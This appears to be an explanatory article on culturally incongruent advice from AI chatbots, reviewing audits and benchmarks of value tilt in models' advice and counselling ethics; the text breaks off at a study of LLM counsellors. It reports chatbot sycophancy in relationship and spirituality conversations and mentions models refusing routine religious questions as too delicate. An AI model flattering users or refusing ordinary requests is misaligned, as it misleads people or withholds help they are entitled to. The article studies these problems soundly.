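# Culturally incongruent advice from AI systems in counselling, education and legal guidance

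## What is culturally incongruent advice?

Advice is culturally incongruent when its values, priorities or assumed rules clash with those the recipient lives by, even if its facts are correct. Human counsellors, teachers and lawyers can give such advice too. Chatbots spread it further because people all over the world now ask a small number of AI systems, built by companies in a handful of countries, about marriages, parents, faith, studies and legal disputes.

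In *The App Understood the Words. It Didn't Understand the Family*, the clinical psychologist Prerna Kohli describes a man in Toronto who had talked to a chatbot about his mother most nights for a year. She called every day from Delhi, at hours that suited her but disrupted his mornings, and she expected him to move back. The chatbot advised him to set clear limits and communicate his needs, and he tried. But people in his family don't refuse requests directly, and Kohli judged that his mother would take the speech he had been rehearsing as a break in their relationship.

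This is one practitioner's anecdote. Kohli publishes no transcript, does not name the chatbot, and sells video sessions to the article's intended readers, Indians living abroad. We cannot tell from the case how common such advice is or whether it leaves people worse off. The case is useful because nothing the man heard was false. Kohli likewise argues that another stock reply, that an adult is free to decide for himself, is legally true but does not help someone weighing a real obligation to an ageing parent.

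### Values, norms and cultures

A value is a goal that a person thinks worth pursuing across many situations, such as independence, security or respect for tradition. People hold many values and rank them by importance. According to the psychologist Schwartz (2022), people everywhere feel a conflict between openness to change and conservation (roughly, going one's own way and keeping to custom), and another between their own advancement and the good of others. A son who follows the chatbot's advice and a son who never would may both care about independence and about their mothers, but rank the two differently.

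The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as the rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for members of a community, and notes that they can govern behaviour without being written down. "Never refuse your mother outright" is an example of an unwritten norm.

Culture is harder to define, and AI researchers tend to use a practical definition. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) divides it into what people make, what they do, and what they know and value. Advice mostly concerns the last two. Ordinary people describe culture slightly differently. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) asked 5,629 people in 13 countries which three social identities mattered most when they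 thought about culture. Religion or tradition was chosen by 48%, family by 39% and nationality by 36%. Ethnicity or tribe was chosen by 70% of Nigerians but only 12% of Italians. A country label alone therefore misses much of what people mean by their culture.

Generalising by country also hides disagreement among people from the same country. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) asked 60 people, five from each of 12 countries, to judge whether an AI system was behaving badly in short written scenes, for instance by stereotyping someone. The scenes raised 11 underlying questions, and the majorities in all 12 countries agreed on only one. People from the same country also disagreed with each other, more in some countries than in others. With only five judges per country, one person can decide the majority, so the study is better evidence that people differ than of what Pakistanis or Canadians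 think.

Much of the research describes such differences on a scale from individualism, which gives priority to personal choice, to collectivism, which gives priority to the family or group. "Set a boundary" is advice from near the individualist end. The scale summarises averages, and a country's reputation is a poor guide even to those. In the survey by van Liemt and colleagues, 48% of Americans put family among the three identities that mattered most to culture, compared with 40% of Indians and 18% of Japanese. This is not the order usually expected of these countries, although the question was about what defines a culture, not whose wishes should prevail in a quarrel.

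WEIRD describes societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. People from these societies make up 12% of humanity but about 80% of participants in psychological research, and online text is similarly skewed towards them. The World Values Survey is a repeated international survey of beliefs and values. Researchers often put its questions to an AI system and compare the replies with those of people in each country. The AI replies have repeatedly leaned towards Western views.

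### How a chatbot comes to favour one answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system that developers train on a very large amount of text. The model learns to estimate which token, meaning a word or fragment of a word, comes next. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, write the quantity it learns as P(next token | all tokens so far, θ), where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. The training objective is to match the text, so if most of the text about difficult mothers recommends frankness, that recommendation becomes the likely continuation.

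Preference training comes afterwards. The developer collects or generates alternative answers, has raters or another model score them, and adjusts the model towards the favoured ones. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how the company did this to improve relationship advice. Its model Claude wrote two answers to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's written principles. Values can therefore enter through the training text, the raters and the principles. Kohli blames the text, saying that its material on family matters is overwhelmingly Western psychological writing. This is plausible, but her article does not test it.

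### Three kinds of mismatch

In a value mismatch, the advice reflects different priorities from the user's, even if both aim for the same outcome. In the Toronto case, Kohli's client may well have wanted what the chatbot recommended, some limit on his mother's demands, but the advice put plain speaking above his mother's dignity. Kohli also offers a composite case of a woman in London who doesn't want her in-laws to stay for the winter. The workable approach in her case is to go through her husband's sister, which takes about six weeks and never involves naming the problem.

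A framework mismatch occurs when advice applies the rules of the wrong country, religion or school of religious law. For example, a tenant in Glasgow who asks how to contest an eviction might get the procedure for England. A jurisdiction is the country, state or community whose law applies to a question, and Scotland and England are separate jurisdictions for evictions. The tenant could miss a deadline by following the English procedure, even if they share every value implicit in the advice.

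A stereotype mismatch arises when advice assumes that the user holds a group's supposed values and the user does not. For example, a woman with a Pakistani surname might ask a chatbot whether to take a job abroad and be told to get her parents' blessing first, though she has not mentioned them and has made her own decisions for twenty years. A similar mismatch is easier to see in images than in text. *Confusing the Map for the Territory*, an opinion piece in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, imagines a marketing professional who asks an image generator for varied Pakistani cityscapes and gets one dusty, chaotic street after another. Ayad and colleagues note that stereotyping can work through framing and choice of detail without any explicit statement about the group. Their judges in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were quicker than the others to call such stereotyping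 bias.

Reducing value mismatches can make stereotype mismatches more likely, and vice versa. *Global AI Cultures*, another opinion piece in the same magazine, describes two errors. Universalism treats AI as if it came from nowhere in particular, and cultural essentialism reduces a culture to a stereotype. A developer who tries to correct universalism by having the model guess people's values from a surname or location risks essentialism. The woman with the job offer would have been better served by the supposedly Western answer, or by a question about what her family expected and whether she cared.

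One reply can also go wrong in several ways. For example, a chatbot answering a question about divorce might both cite another country's waiting period and treat personal happiness as the only consideration.

### Neighbouring problems

Culturally incongruent advice differs from plain factual error. A wrong boiling point for water, for example, is wrong for everybody, whatever their culture. The two overlap in framework mismatches, where a statement may be accurate in England but false for a tenant in Glasgow. Value mismatches are harder to catch because advice that contains one can still pass a complete fact-check.

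A refusal contains no advice, so a model that declines to discuss a family dispute has not ranked the user's duties wrongly. But a refusal, like culturally incongruent advice, can rest on a norm that the user does not share. For example, a model may treat a religious question as too delicate to answer when the user considers it routine.

Unequal treatment means that some groups get worse service than others, for example because a model handles their language badly. Advice can be incongruent even when treatment is equal. A chatbot could advise every user to set boundaries, in flawless Hindi or English, and the advice would still be incongruent for many of them. Stereotype mismatches overlap with unequal treatment, since users get a different answer because of a group they are associated with.

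Culturally congruent advice can still disagree with the user. A grandmother who shares all of a young man's values may still tell him that he is behaving badly. Sycophantic advice, which tells users whatever they want to hear, may look culturally sensitive without being so. Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall.

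### Where the idea comes from

The term goes back to a short position paper, *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*, in which Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022) argued that culture enters an AI system twice. It enters during development, through the data, the labels people attach to the data, and the developers' habits, and again in use, through the expectations people bring to the system. When the assumptions built in during development conflict with the norms where the system is used, it misreads or misrepresents people. The researchers called these failures cultural incongruencies.

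They listed five kinds of harm. AI systems may work less well for some cultures, as when a vision system cannot recognise a woomera, an Australian spear thrower. They may impose their developers' categories on everyone else. They may rely on safety measures that fail elsewhere, such as pedestrian detection tuned to Western streets. They may violate a community's values, for instance by mixing sacred words with profane ones. They may also erase a culture by simplifying it, as when an image generator can picture Islam only as a mosque.

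The paper reports no experiment, and it covers language and vision systems in general, with little about advice. The harms it describes correspond only loosely to the three mismatches. Violated values come closest to value mismatch, imposed categories to framework mismatch, and simplification to stereotype mismatch. The paper considers cultures within national and regional boundaries, whereas advice goes to one person, who may live by only some of their neighbours' beliefs. Prabhakaran and colleagues recognise that culture is difficult to represent as something fixed in software. They describe it as something people constantly transmit and transform, and they decline to make a perfectly competent system the goal.

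Prabhakaran is more confident about measurement in later work with Dev and colleagues, which breaks "cultural intelligence" into abilities that researchers could test separately: noticing that a question depends on culture, working out whose culture is relevant, and answering well within it. Many framework mismatches would begin at the second step. For example, a user with an American internet address who writes "flat" for an apartment gives conflicting clues. Under the framework, the model should acknowledge this ambiguity rather than fall back on a Western default.

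### How many people ask

The best figures for 2026 come from surveys that asked different questions of different populations, so they can't be combined into a single total. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that about half used chatbots and one in ten used them for emotional support. The share using them for emotional support was one in five among adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). A survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries by the insurer AXA and the polling firm Ipsos found that more than six in ten seek mental health advice through AI (reported in Euronews, 2026). "Advice" is broader than "emotional support" and the countries differ, but that seems unlikely to explain all of a sixfold gap. Pew's figure is the safer one for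 American adults.

*The Rise of AI Companions*, a report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of American adults online used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in May 2026. Of that group, 39% had used it to think about career or education, 31% about major family issues, 30% about legal matters and 26% about spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. So about 8% of all adults online had used AI to think about legal matters, and about 7% about their beliefs. Both figures are minimums, because the poll put these questions only to the 27%.

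Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept the approximately 639,000 that came from distinct users. In roughly 6% of these, users asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those conversations, 27% were about health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% money. An automated classifier sorted the conversations, and Claude's users are not a representative sample of any country's population.

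The most direct evidence on legal guidance is British. For *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, the law reform charity JUSTICE and its research partner surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help with it. These 233 people used an average of 3.7 sources, and only 6% relied on AI alone, so most had some chance of hearing a second opinion.

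Students ask AI for advice more often. *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026), a report by Britain's university admissions service, UCAS, includes a survey of 3,840 AI users. Of these, 48% had used AI to explore higher education, but only 10% trusted it with important decisions. In the United States, Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* reports that 35% of college students get career advice from AI at least weekly.

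Nearly all of these numbers describe rich Western countries, where a Western default does the least damage. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, is the main exception. It draws on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. In each country, between 55% and 64% of the conversations were personal rather than for work or coursework. Religious queries formed a distinct theme in Nigeria and Pakistan, and self-reflection and emotional support ranked among the top five themes in Brazil. The participants came from a crowdsourcing site and were already active ChatGPT users, so their histories can't show what share of Nigerians or Brazilians ask a chatbot for advice.

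## How far does AI advice depart from local values, and why?

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), an April 2026 paper by an independent researcher, is one of the most direct attempts to measure how far AI advice departs from local values. It put ten personal dilemmas to three AI models for users in ten countries and compared the advice with answers to the World Values Survey. Its main finding is that all three models give more individualist advice than local values would predict. That finding relies on a seriously flawed measure, but some of the underlying results do not.

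### Ten dilemmas, ten countries

The dilemmas are short first-person stories, each ending "What should I do?" A student hates the degree their parents borrowed money to pay for. A woman married for six months has a job that her husband and both families want her to leave. An employee is certain that their manager is wrong, but open objection counts as disrespect in their workplace. Two more stories are about marriage, one involving an arranged match that stirs no feeling and the other a long-unhappy couple with young children. In the others, an eldest child with ageing parents has an offer abroad, a family considers therapy shameful, a religious festival clashes with a career opportunity, a patient distrusts a prescription, and someone discovers that a relative is harming outsiders.

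Jeripity Venkata sent the ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three leading models of early 2026. The American version was in English and named no country. Each of the other nine countries (Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany and Japan) had three versions: one in the local language with no country named, one in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and one in English with that sentence. Nigeria's versions were all in English. This made 28 versions of each dilemma and 840 answers across the three models.

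Two LLM judges, language models used to score other models' answers, then rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) through 3 (balanced) to 5 (strongly individualist). The advice score is the average of their ratings. To represent local values, Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma to one World Values Survey question, took each country's average answer, and rescaled it to the same 1-to-5 scale to get the anchor. The gap is the advice score minus the anchor, so a positive gap means the advice is more individualist than the country's survey answers.

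The average gap was +0.76. It was similar for GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) and smaller for Gemini (+0.46). Nigeria had the largest gap of any country (+1.85), India's was +0.82, and Japan's was the only negative one (−0.43). Jeripity Venkata concluded that the models' advice to Japanese users fitted an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as more group-minded than they now are. Among the topics, the gap was largest for the wife's career (+1.85) and the arranged match (about +1.8), followed by the unhappy marriage (+1.44). It was clearly negative only for the employee who wanted to challenge a manager (−0.26).

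### Faults in the yardstick

Jeripity Venkata illustrates the calculation with the Indian version of the wife's dilemma, subtracting an anchor of 2.08 from an advice score of 3.9 to get a gap of +1.82. But the paper's table of anchors lists India at 1.00 for this dilemma, which would make the gap +2.90. The figure of 2.08 is India's average across all five survey questions in the study. The error seems confined to the example, because India's ten anchors in the table average 2.22 and the advice for Indian users averages 3.04, which gives the published difference of +0.82.

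The 1.00 is odd in itself. According to the paper, the rescaling formula is

anchor = 1 + 4 × (country's average − lowest possible answer) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer).

Under this formula, a country can score exactly 1 or 5 only if everyone surveyed gave the same extreme answer. India is at 1.00 on gender roles, China at 1.00 on authority and Nigeria at 1.00 on divorce, while Mexico is at 5.00 on authority, Germany at 5.00 on obedience, and Japan at 5.00 on both divorce and religion. Jeripity Venkata describes these as averages that fell at the floor or ceiling of the question's scale, but no national sample is that unanimous. More probably, the calculation stretched each scale between the lowest and highest countries in some larger set, so that 1 means "lowest country" and not "strongly collectivist". If so, the subtraction compares a judge's rating of a text with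 an anchor that shows a country's position relative to other countries, and neither the size nor the sign of the difference has a clear meaning.

The survey questions are a bigger problem. The audit identifies them by code, and the official questionnaire for Wave 7 of the World Values Survey (2017–2022) shows what each code stands for.

| Code | Label in the audit | Question in the survey |
|---|---|---|
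| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in the respondent's life |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Q45 | Divorce attitudes | Whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing |
| Q71 | Authority | How much confidence the respondent has in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | How much confidence the respondent has in universities |

Only the religion label fits its question. The question about confidence in the government is loosely related to deference to a manager, but the other three questions are unrelated to their labels. If the codes are right, the audit compared advice about an arranged marriage with opinions on respect for authority, and advice about a wife's career with trust in universities. The data files for single countries use the same wording. In IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a catalogue entry for the Japanese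 data, Q45 is about respect for authority, and IHSN lists Germany's Q31 as the question about business executives.

The anchors suggest that Jeripity Venkata used the wrong survey questions, rather than using the right ones and printing the wrong codes. If the gender anchors measured gender attitudes, Nigerians (2.40) would be less traditional about women than Germans (2.09). If the divorce anchors measured attitudes to divorce, South Koreans (3.67) would be far more permissive than Germans (2.35) or Americans (2.10). Both orderings would be surprising, but questions about trust in universities and respect for authority could easily produce them. The paper's validation step would not have caught the problem. Jeripity Venkata asked another model, GPT-4o, to match the dilemmas to the five survey variables, and it agreed on seven of the ten. That checks whether "divorce" is a sensible theme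 for an arranged marriage, but it provides little evidence that Q45 measures attitudes to divorce.

The questionnaire contains better candidates, such as Q38, on whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. This is almost exactly the dilemma of the eldest child with an offer abroad.

Even if the anchors are accurate, they don't support the pattern Jeripity Venkata describes, in which the gap widens as a society becomes less individualist. The table below averages the paper's figures by country. The gaps for Nigeria, India, Germany and Japan are as published, and the others are calculated from the first two columns, with small differences from rounding.

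| Country | Average advice score | Average anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.16 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.68 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

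India has the fifth-largest gap, although the paper singles it out with Nigeria as having the largest. Its gap is only slightly larger than those of Germany and the United States, so by this measure the models are nearly as far from Western values as from Indian ones. The paper found no statistically significant relationship between a country's anchor and the models' advice. The Japanese exception, a negative gap, also comes from the anchors. Japanese users got advice that scored about the same as the advice for Mexican and Chinese users, but Japan's average anchor is the highest of the ten, partly because of the 5.00s on "divorce" and religion.

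### What is left without the anchors

The advice scores don't depend on the survey. They average about 3.8, which is on the individualist side of balanced. The published gaps imply scores of about 4.3 for advice on the wife's career, 4.2 for the arranged match and 3.1 for challenging a manager. So even without the survey, advice differed between home and work, with the models favouring personal choice in marriage and staying close to neutral about the office.

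Among the prompts in local languages, naming the user's country ("I am from...") also lowered the average score, from 3.94 to 3.74. The score fell in seven of the nine countries, most sharply in Mexico (from 4.05 to 3.52), and rose slightly in Germany and Brazil. India stands out because its scores were low in every version, between 2.93 and 3.15, so advice for Indian users was about balanced however one reads the scale's anchors.

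The effect of language was smaller and less certain. With the country named in both cases, Claude's advice scored 0.14 lower in the local language than in English, while Gemini's scored 0.14 higher. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. The results for Claude and Gemini are borderline after allowing for the three tests. All the translations also came from Google Translate, so awkward phrasing in Hindi or Korean could explain part of these differences.

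The reliability of the scores depends on the two judges, whose ratings correlated at r = 0.575 and so shared only about a third of their variation (0.575² ≈ 0.33). No person checked either judge. The judges saw the answer and the user's country but not the dilemma, so they might have marked the same advice differently for an Indian and an American. When the prompt named no country, the Nigerian and American versions were identical, and the scores were 4.17 and 4.23. Knowing the country therefore seems to have affected the judges little, at least for that pair. The identical prompts are also a flaw in the Nigerian result, because in a third of the Nigerian cases the models could not have known that the user was Nigerian.

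The dilemmas themselves may also produce individualist scores. Jeripity Venkata aimed to make them even-handed, but the narrators usually make clear what they want. The student feels suffocated, the wife does not want to give up her career, and the person with anxiety needs help. Any adviser who helps people do what they already want will look individualist on such questions, and many aunts in Lagos would presumably also tell a niece who needed help with anxiety to see the therapist.

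### Other ways of measuring the tilt

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) avoids scoring advice by having models choose between prepared answers. It contains 2,182 everyday dilemmas about family, work, education and other subjects, each with ten possible answers. Each answer represents one of ten groups of societies from GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership in 62 societies. The answers do not name their group, and their order varies. A model with no preference would pick each group's answer 10% of the time.

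All 17 models picked the Nordic answer most often, on average 20.2% of the time. The share ranged from 16.1% for a model from Cohere to 30.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and was highest on family questions (23.9% on average). The models picked answers from Eastern Europe (5.6%) and the Middle East and North Africa (5.8%) least often. Calling this pattern "Western" is too simple, because Sub-Saharan Africa came third at 11.5%, just ahead of the English-speaking countries at 11.3%, and when the models explained their choices, they most often cited loyalty to family and close groups.

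The benchmark's weak point is that OpenAI's model o3 wrote all ten answers to each dilemma, working from descriptions of the regions. Six reviewers checked that the answers were reasonable and distinct, but the Nordic answer may simply have been the most agreeable compromise of the ten. Rahman and Salam did not ask people from the regions to choose, so we don't know whether readers in Cairo would have picked it too. The dilemmas were also only in English and did not state the user's culture, so the benchmark measures what models prefer by default and does not measure how well they adapt.

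*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) turned 55 World Values Survey questions into requests for open-ended advice. For example, the question of whether homosexuality is ever justifiable became a message from a father whose 19-year-old son had just come out, with the grandparents urging disapproval and the father's wife urging support. Claude Sonnet 4 answered each request once without a country and once for each of 12 countries, using an opening line such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". Another copy of Claude rated the 715 replies on the survey's answer scales. A human coder independently rated 40 of them and agreed closely, with an average difference of less than a fifth of a scale point.

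Claude leaned towards one side while acknowledging others in 61% of replies and gave a clear directive in 30%. It left the matter to the user's own culture or values in only 3.5%. On gender and family, 80% of replies were directive. Naming a country barely changed Claude's position. Three quarters of the comparisons showed no change, and the rest moved towards the named country's survey average 60% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

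This appears to contradict the audit, in which naming a country made the advice less individualist. The two studies tested different versions of Claude and also measured different things. A reply to the father in Egypt could include more advice on handling the grandparents without suggesting that his son had done wrong. A judge scoring individualism would probably give that reply a lower score, while a judge scoring whether it treats homosexuality as justifiable would see no change. Neither researcher tested this explanation, but if it is right, naming a country affects how much of the advice concerns the family more than it affects the moral judgment.

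Pourdavood also gave Claude the survey questions directly. Across 52 questions, its answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (r = 0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand, and least with those of Pakistan and Libya (about 0.29 and 0.28). The United States came 14th. On 31 of 47 questions, Claude's answer lay outside the range of the 90 countries' averages, which Pourdavood interprets as a position that no human population holds. This is less striking than it sounds, because a country's average can reach the end of a scale only if everyone gives that answer. On homosexuality, for example, Claude answered 10 out of 10 and the most permissive country averaged 9.02, so any individual Dane or Icelander who answers 10 is also outside the range.

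Language is another cue that a model might use. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) took 600 questions about work, friends, partners and family from an English-language advice forum and gave them to eight models in 13 languages. In one test, the model had to choose between three kinds of action: confrontation (raising the problem with the other person or someone in authority), disengagement (stepping back) and redirection (a less direct route, such as mediation or compromise).

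| How the model answered | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| In the other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |
| In English, as a "native speaker" of that language | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |

Answering in the user's language moved about one recommendation in twenty from confrontation to redirection, and telling the model to act as a native speaker moved far fewer. Redirection includes solutions like the one Kohli described for the woman in London, who dealt with her in-laws through her husband's sister. But it was already the models' most common choice in English, which contradicts the idea that chatbots always recommend a frank talk. Won and Hu did not compare the models' choices with those of real speakers of the 12 other languages, so they can show that the advice changes with language, but not that the change makes it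 more suitable.

Asking a model for advice in the local language may not bring its answers closer to local values. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that one model's moral judgments varied with the language of the question, but the variation did not preserve the differences that surveys find between countries.

The clearest exception to a simple individualist tilt comes from work on emotions. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 598 European American and Latin American participants in an earlier psychological study, who had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. European Americans gave higher ratings to emotions that set a person apart, such as pride, than to emotions that draw people together, such as friendliness.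 Latin Americans did the reverse. All six models gave higher ratings to the emotions that draw people together, even when playing a European American. They therefore made the supposedly individualist group look more sociable than it was, which would be hard to predict from the idea that models simply reproduce American individualism. The study did not test advice, and its results for negative emotions need some caution because its table and text classify anger and guilt in opposite ways.

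All of these tests rely on questions that researchers chose. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, used real conversations instead. It sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for judgment more than fact. Claude models labelled the values that each reply stated or implied, producing 3,307 different labels. The most frequent were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). In relationship advice, "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" were the most over-represented values compared with other tasks. "Filial piety" was one of thousands of rare values.

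The strong association between "healthy boundaries" and relationship advice fits what Kohli's client in Toronto heard. It does not show a mismatch, because Huang and colleagues did not break the results down by users' country or culture, and many users may have wanted advice about boundaries. A value can also be over-represented in relationship advice without being common there. Jeripity Venkata cites this study as finding that Claude expresses values such as personal autonomy in about 35% of exchanges, but autonomy is not on the published list of the ten most common values. The tenth, accuracy, appeared in only 5.3% of conversations, so no single value missing from the list could come near 35%.

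### Where the tilt might come from

The most common explanation is the training text. Jeripity Venkata, like Kohli, blames its Western slant, and points particularly to self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts, which tend to treat personal choice as a sign of health. But none of these researchers examined a training set or trained a model on a different mix. To test the explanation directly, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one without the self-help and therapy material, and give both the same dilemmas.

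The indirect evidence is mixed. Won and Hu found that the same model confronts less in other languages, as one would expect if texts in different languages contain different styles of advice. In Rahman and Salam's comparison, models from the same developer made similar choices, but models from the same country did not. DeepSeek and Qwen are both Chinese, yet DeepSeek was grouped with Anthropic's and Meta's models, and Qwen with Google's and OpenAI's. This suggests that shared text or similar training methods matter more than where a company is based, but it doesn't show which of the two matters.

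Jeripity Venkata also uses training text to explain why the models were more cautious at work than at home, arguing that management guides and professional forums advise employees to respect the hierarchy. They may do so, but the dilemma includes a warning that objecting to a senior could seriously damage the narrator's career, and a sensible adviser would recommend tact for that reason alone. The suggestion that Gemini scored lower because its training covered more languages is also a guess, since Gemini differs from Claude and GPT-5.4 in too many ways for a comparison of three models to show which difference was responsible.

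Preference training could also tilt advice towards independence. If most raters come from English-speaking countries, they may prefer answers that affirm the user's independence, and users who like such answers may reinforce them through their feedback. Jeripity Venkata suggests both ideas but gives no data on who the raters were or what they favoured. A developer could test them by having raters in, say, Lagos and Ohio score the same pairs of answers, training a copy of the model on each set of scores, and comparing the advice.

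Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. Pourdavood argues that the phrasing of such principles pushes answers to extremes. Repeatedly applying an instruction to choose the "least discriminatory" response leads to the end of the scale rather than to any country's average. Pourdavood also gives evidence that the values come from training. Removing the instruction telling Claude to answer as a survey participant raised refusals from 15% to 44%, but on the 33 questions that Claude answered both ways, the answers were almost the same (r = 0.98). A smaller Claude model also gave very similar answers.

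These results show that the positions are built into the trained model and do not depend on that instruction. They don't show that the constitution put them there, as Pourdavood acknowledges, because the training text and the raters' preferences also shape the trained model. The audit gives another reason to doubt the constitution's role. Jeripity Venkata suggests that principles favouring autonomy explain Claude's high score, but GPT-5.4, which another company trained, scored slightly higher. Pourdavood describes an experiment that comes closer to testing a constitution's effect. Around 1,000 Americans helped to write a constitution, and a model trained on it showed less bias on several measures than one trained on the researchers' version. So changing the principles can change the model. But nobody outside the United States took part, and less bias on those measures need not mean advice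 that gives more weight to parents.

A simpler possibility, little discussed in these papers, is that models tend to side with the user. Huang and colleagues found that when users expressed values of their own, Claude supported those values about two thirds of the time and resisted them in about one case in twelve. In most of the audit's dilemmas, the user wants to avoid something the family wants. A model that sided with every user would therefore score as individualist on those questions, even if it had no general tendency to favour individuals over families. None of these studies tested this by presenting the same dilemmas from the other side, for example with a mother in Delhi asking how to persuade her son in Toronto to come home. If the model still defended the son's independence, that would be good evidence of a value tilt, whereas if it helped the mother make her case, much of the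 audit's result would depend on who was asking.

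## What goes wrong when people use AI as a counsellor?

Most tests for cultural bias in AI score single answers to questions that researchers have written, whereas counselling is a longer conversation. Human counsellors work under professional rules that cover culture as well as competence, so they can judge a chatbot's replies by the standards they would apply to a colleague.

### Culture in the professional rules

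The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, can expel members who break the enforceable rules in its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2002, current version 2017). Under one of these rules, Standard 2.01(b), psychologists must get the necessary training or supervision, or refer the client to someone else, when professional knowledge shows that a service cannot work properly without an understanding of the client's culture or religion. Standard 3.01 forbids unfair discrimination on grounds that include culture, national origin and religion. The code also contains ideals, which are not enforceable. One of them, Principle E, asks psychologists to respect cultural and religious differences and consider them in their work.

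Principle E also commits psychologists to respect a client's right to self-determination, so the code does not tell them to side with the family. A psychologist who met Kohli's client in Toronto could not simply tell him to go home to Delhi, but would also fall short of the code by advising him without finding out what his mother's calls meant to him. A counsellor from a different background can meet this duty by asking and learning.

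APA has been revising the code. In June 2025 a task force was still working through thousands of public comments, according to the International Association of Applied Psychology (IAAP).

### Does culturally adapted therapy work better?

Whether a service needs cultural knowledge to be effective is partly a question for clinical trials. Researchers have tested therapies that use the client's own idioms, draw examples from the client's daily life, or set goals that give weight to family or faith. They usually report the result as an effect size:

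d = (average outcome with adapted therapy − average outcome in the comparison group) / standard deviation

A closely related measure, g, includes a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

Published estimates of the benefit of culturally adapted psychological treatment vary widely. *A two-way street*, a 2013 review, found that earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) put the benefit between 0.21 and 0.46. It warned that many of the underlying studies were small and used outcome measures that lacked validity across cultural groups. For depression alone, *The methods and outcomes of cultural adaptations of psychological treatments* pooled 16 studies with 4,162 participants and found a benefit of 0.72. A later meta-analysis of 136 studies found 0.67, according to *Assessing the efficacy of a culturally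 adapted cognitive behavioural internet-delivered treatment*, the plan for a trial of adapted online therapy.

*The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Wakif, Ip and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these analyses, pooled 16 trials with 4,787 participants. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Adapted CBT reduced anxiety by 0.86 standard deviations more than the comparison conditions, but the confidence interval was wide (0.07 to 1.66). The paper's conclusion about depression is the most cautious of the group, because the results for depression and post-traumatic stress favoured adapted CBT but were not statistically significant.

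Twelve of the 16 trials compared adapted CBT with usual care or a waiting list. Clients did better with adapted CBT, but these trials don't show that the adaptation made the difference, because ordinary CBT would probably have beaten a waiting list too. Only four trials used an active alternative, such as standard CBT, muscle relaxation or befriending. The pooled figures also mix religious adaptations with linguistic and cultural ones, so they can't show what religious adaptation adds.

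Adapted therapy clearly helps some people, and the adaptation probably contributes, but these figures don't show how much. Part of the gain may come from better attendance. Wakif and colleagues mention an earlier meta-analysis of 76 studies in which adapted treatments improved attendance as well as symptoms. They excluded apps and web-based programmes from their own analysis, so it doesn't show whether an AI system could do the adapting.

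### Eighteen months with AI counsellors

The most detailed study of chatbots by counselling standards is *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). Between May 2023 and October 2024, the researchers followed seven peer counsellors from an online support platform. The counsellors, who were trained in CBT techniques, wrote instructions telling various language models to act as CBT counsellors. They tested the chatbots on themselves in 110 sessions, met weekly to discuss what had gone wrong, and rewrote the instructions.

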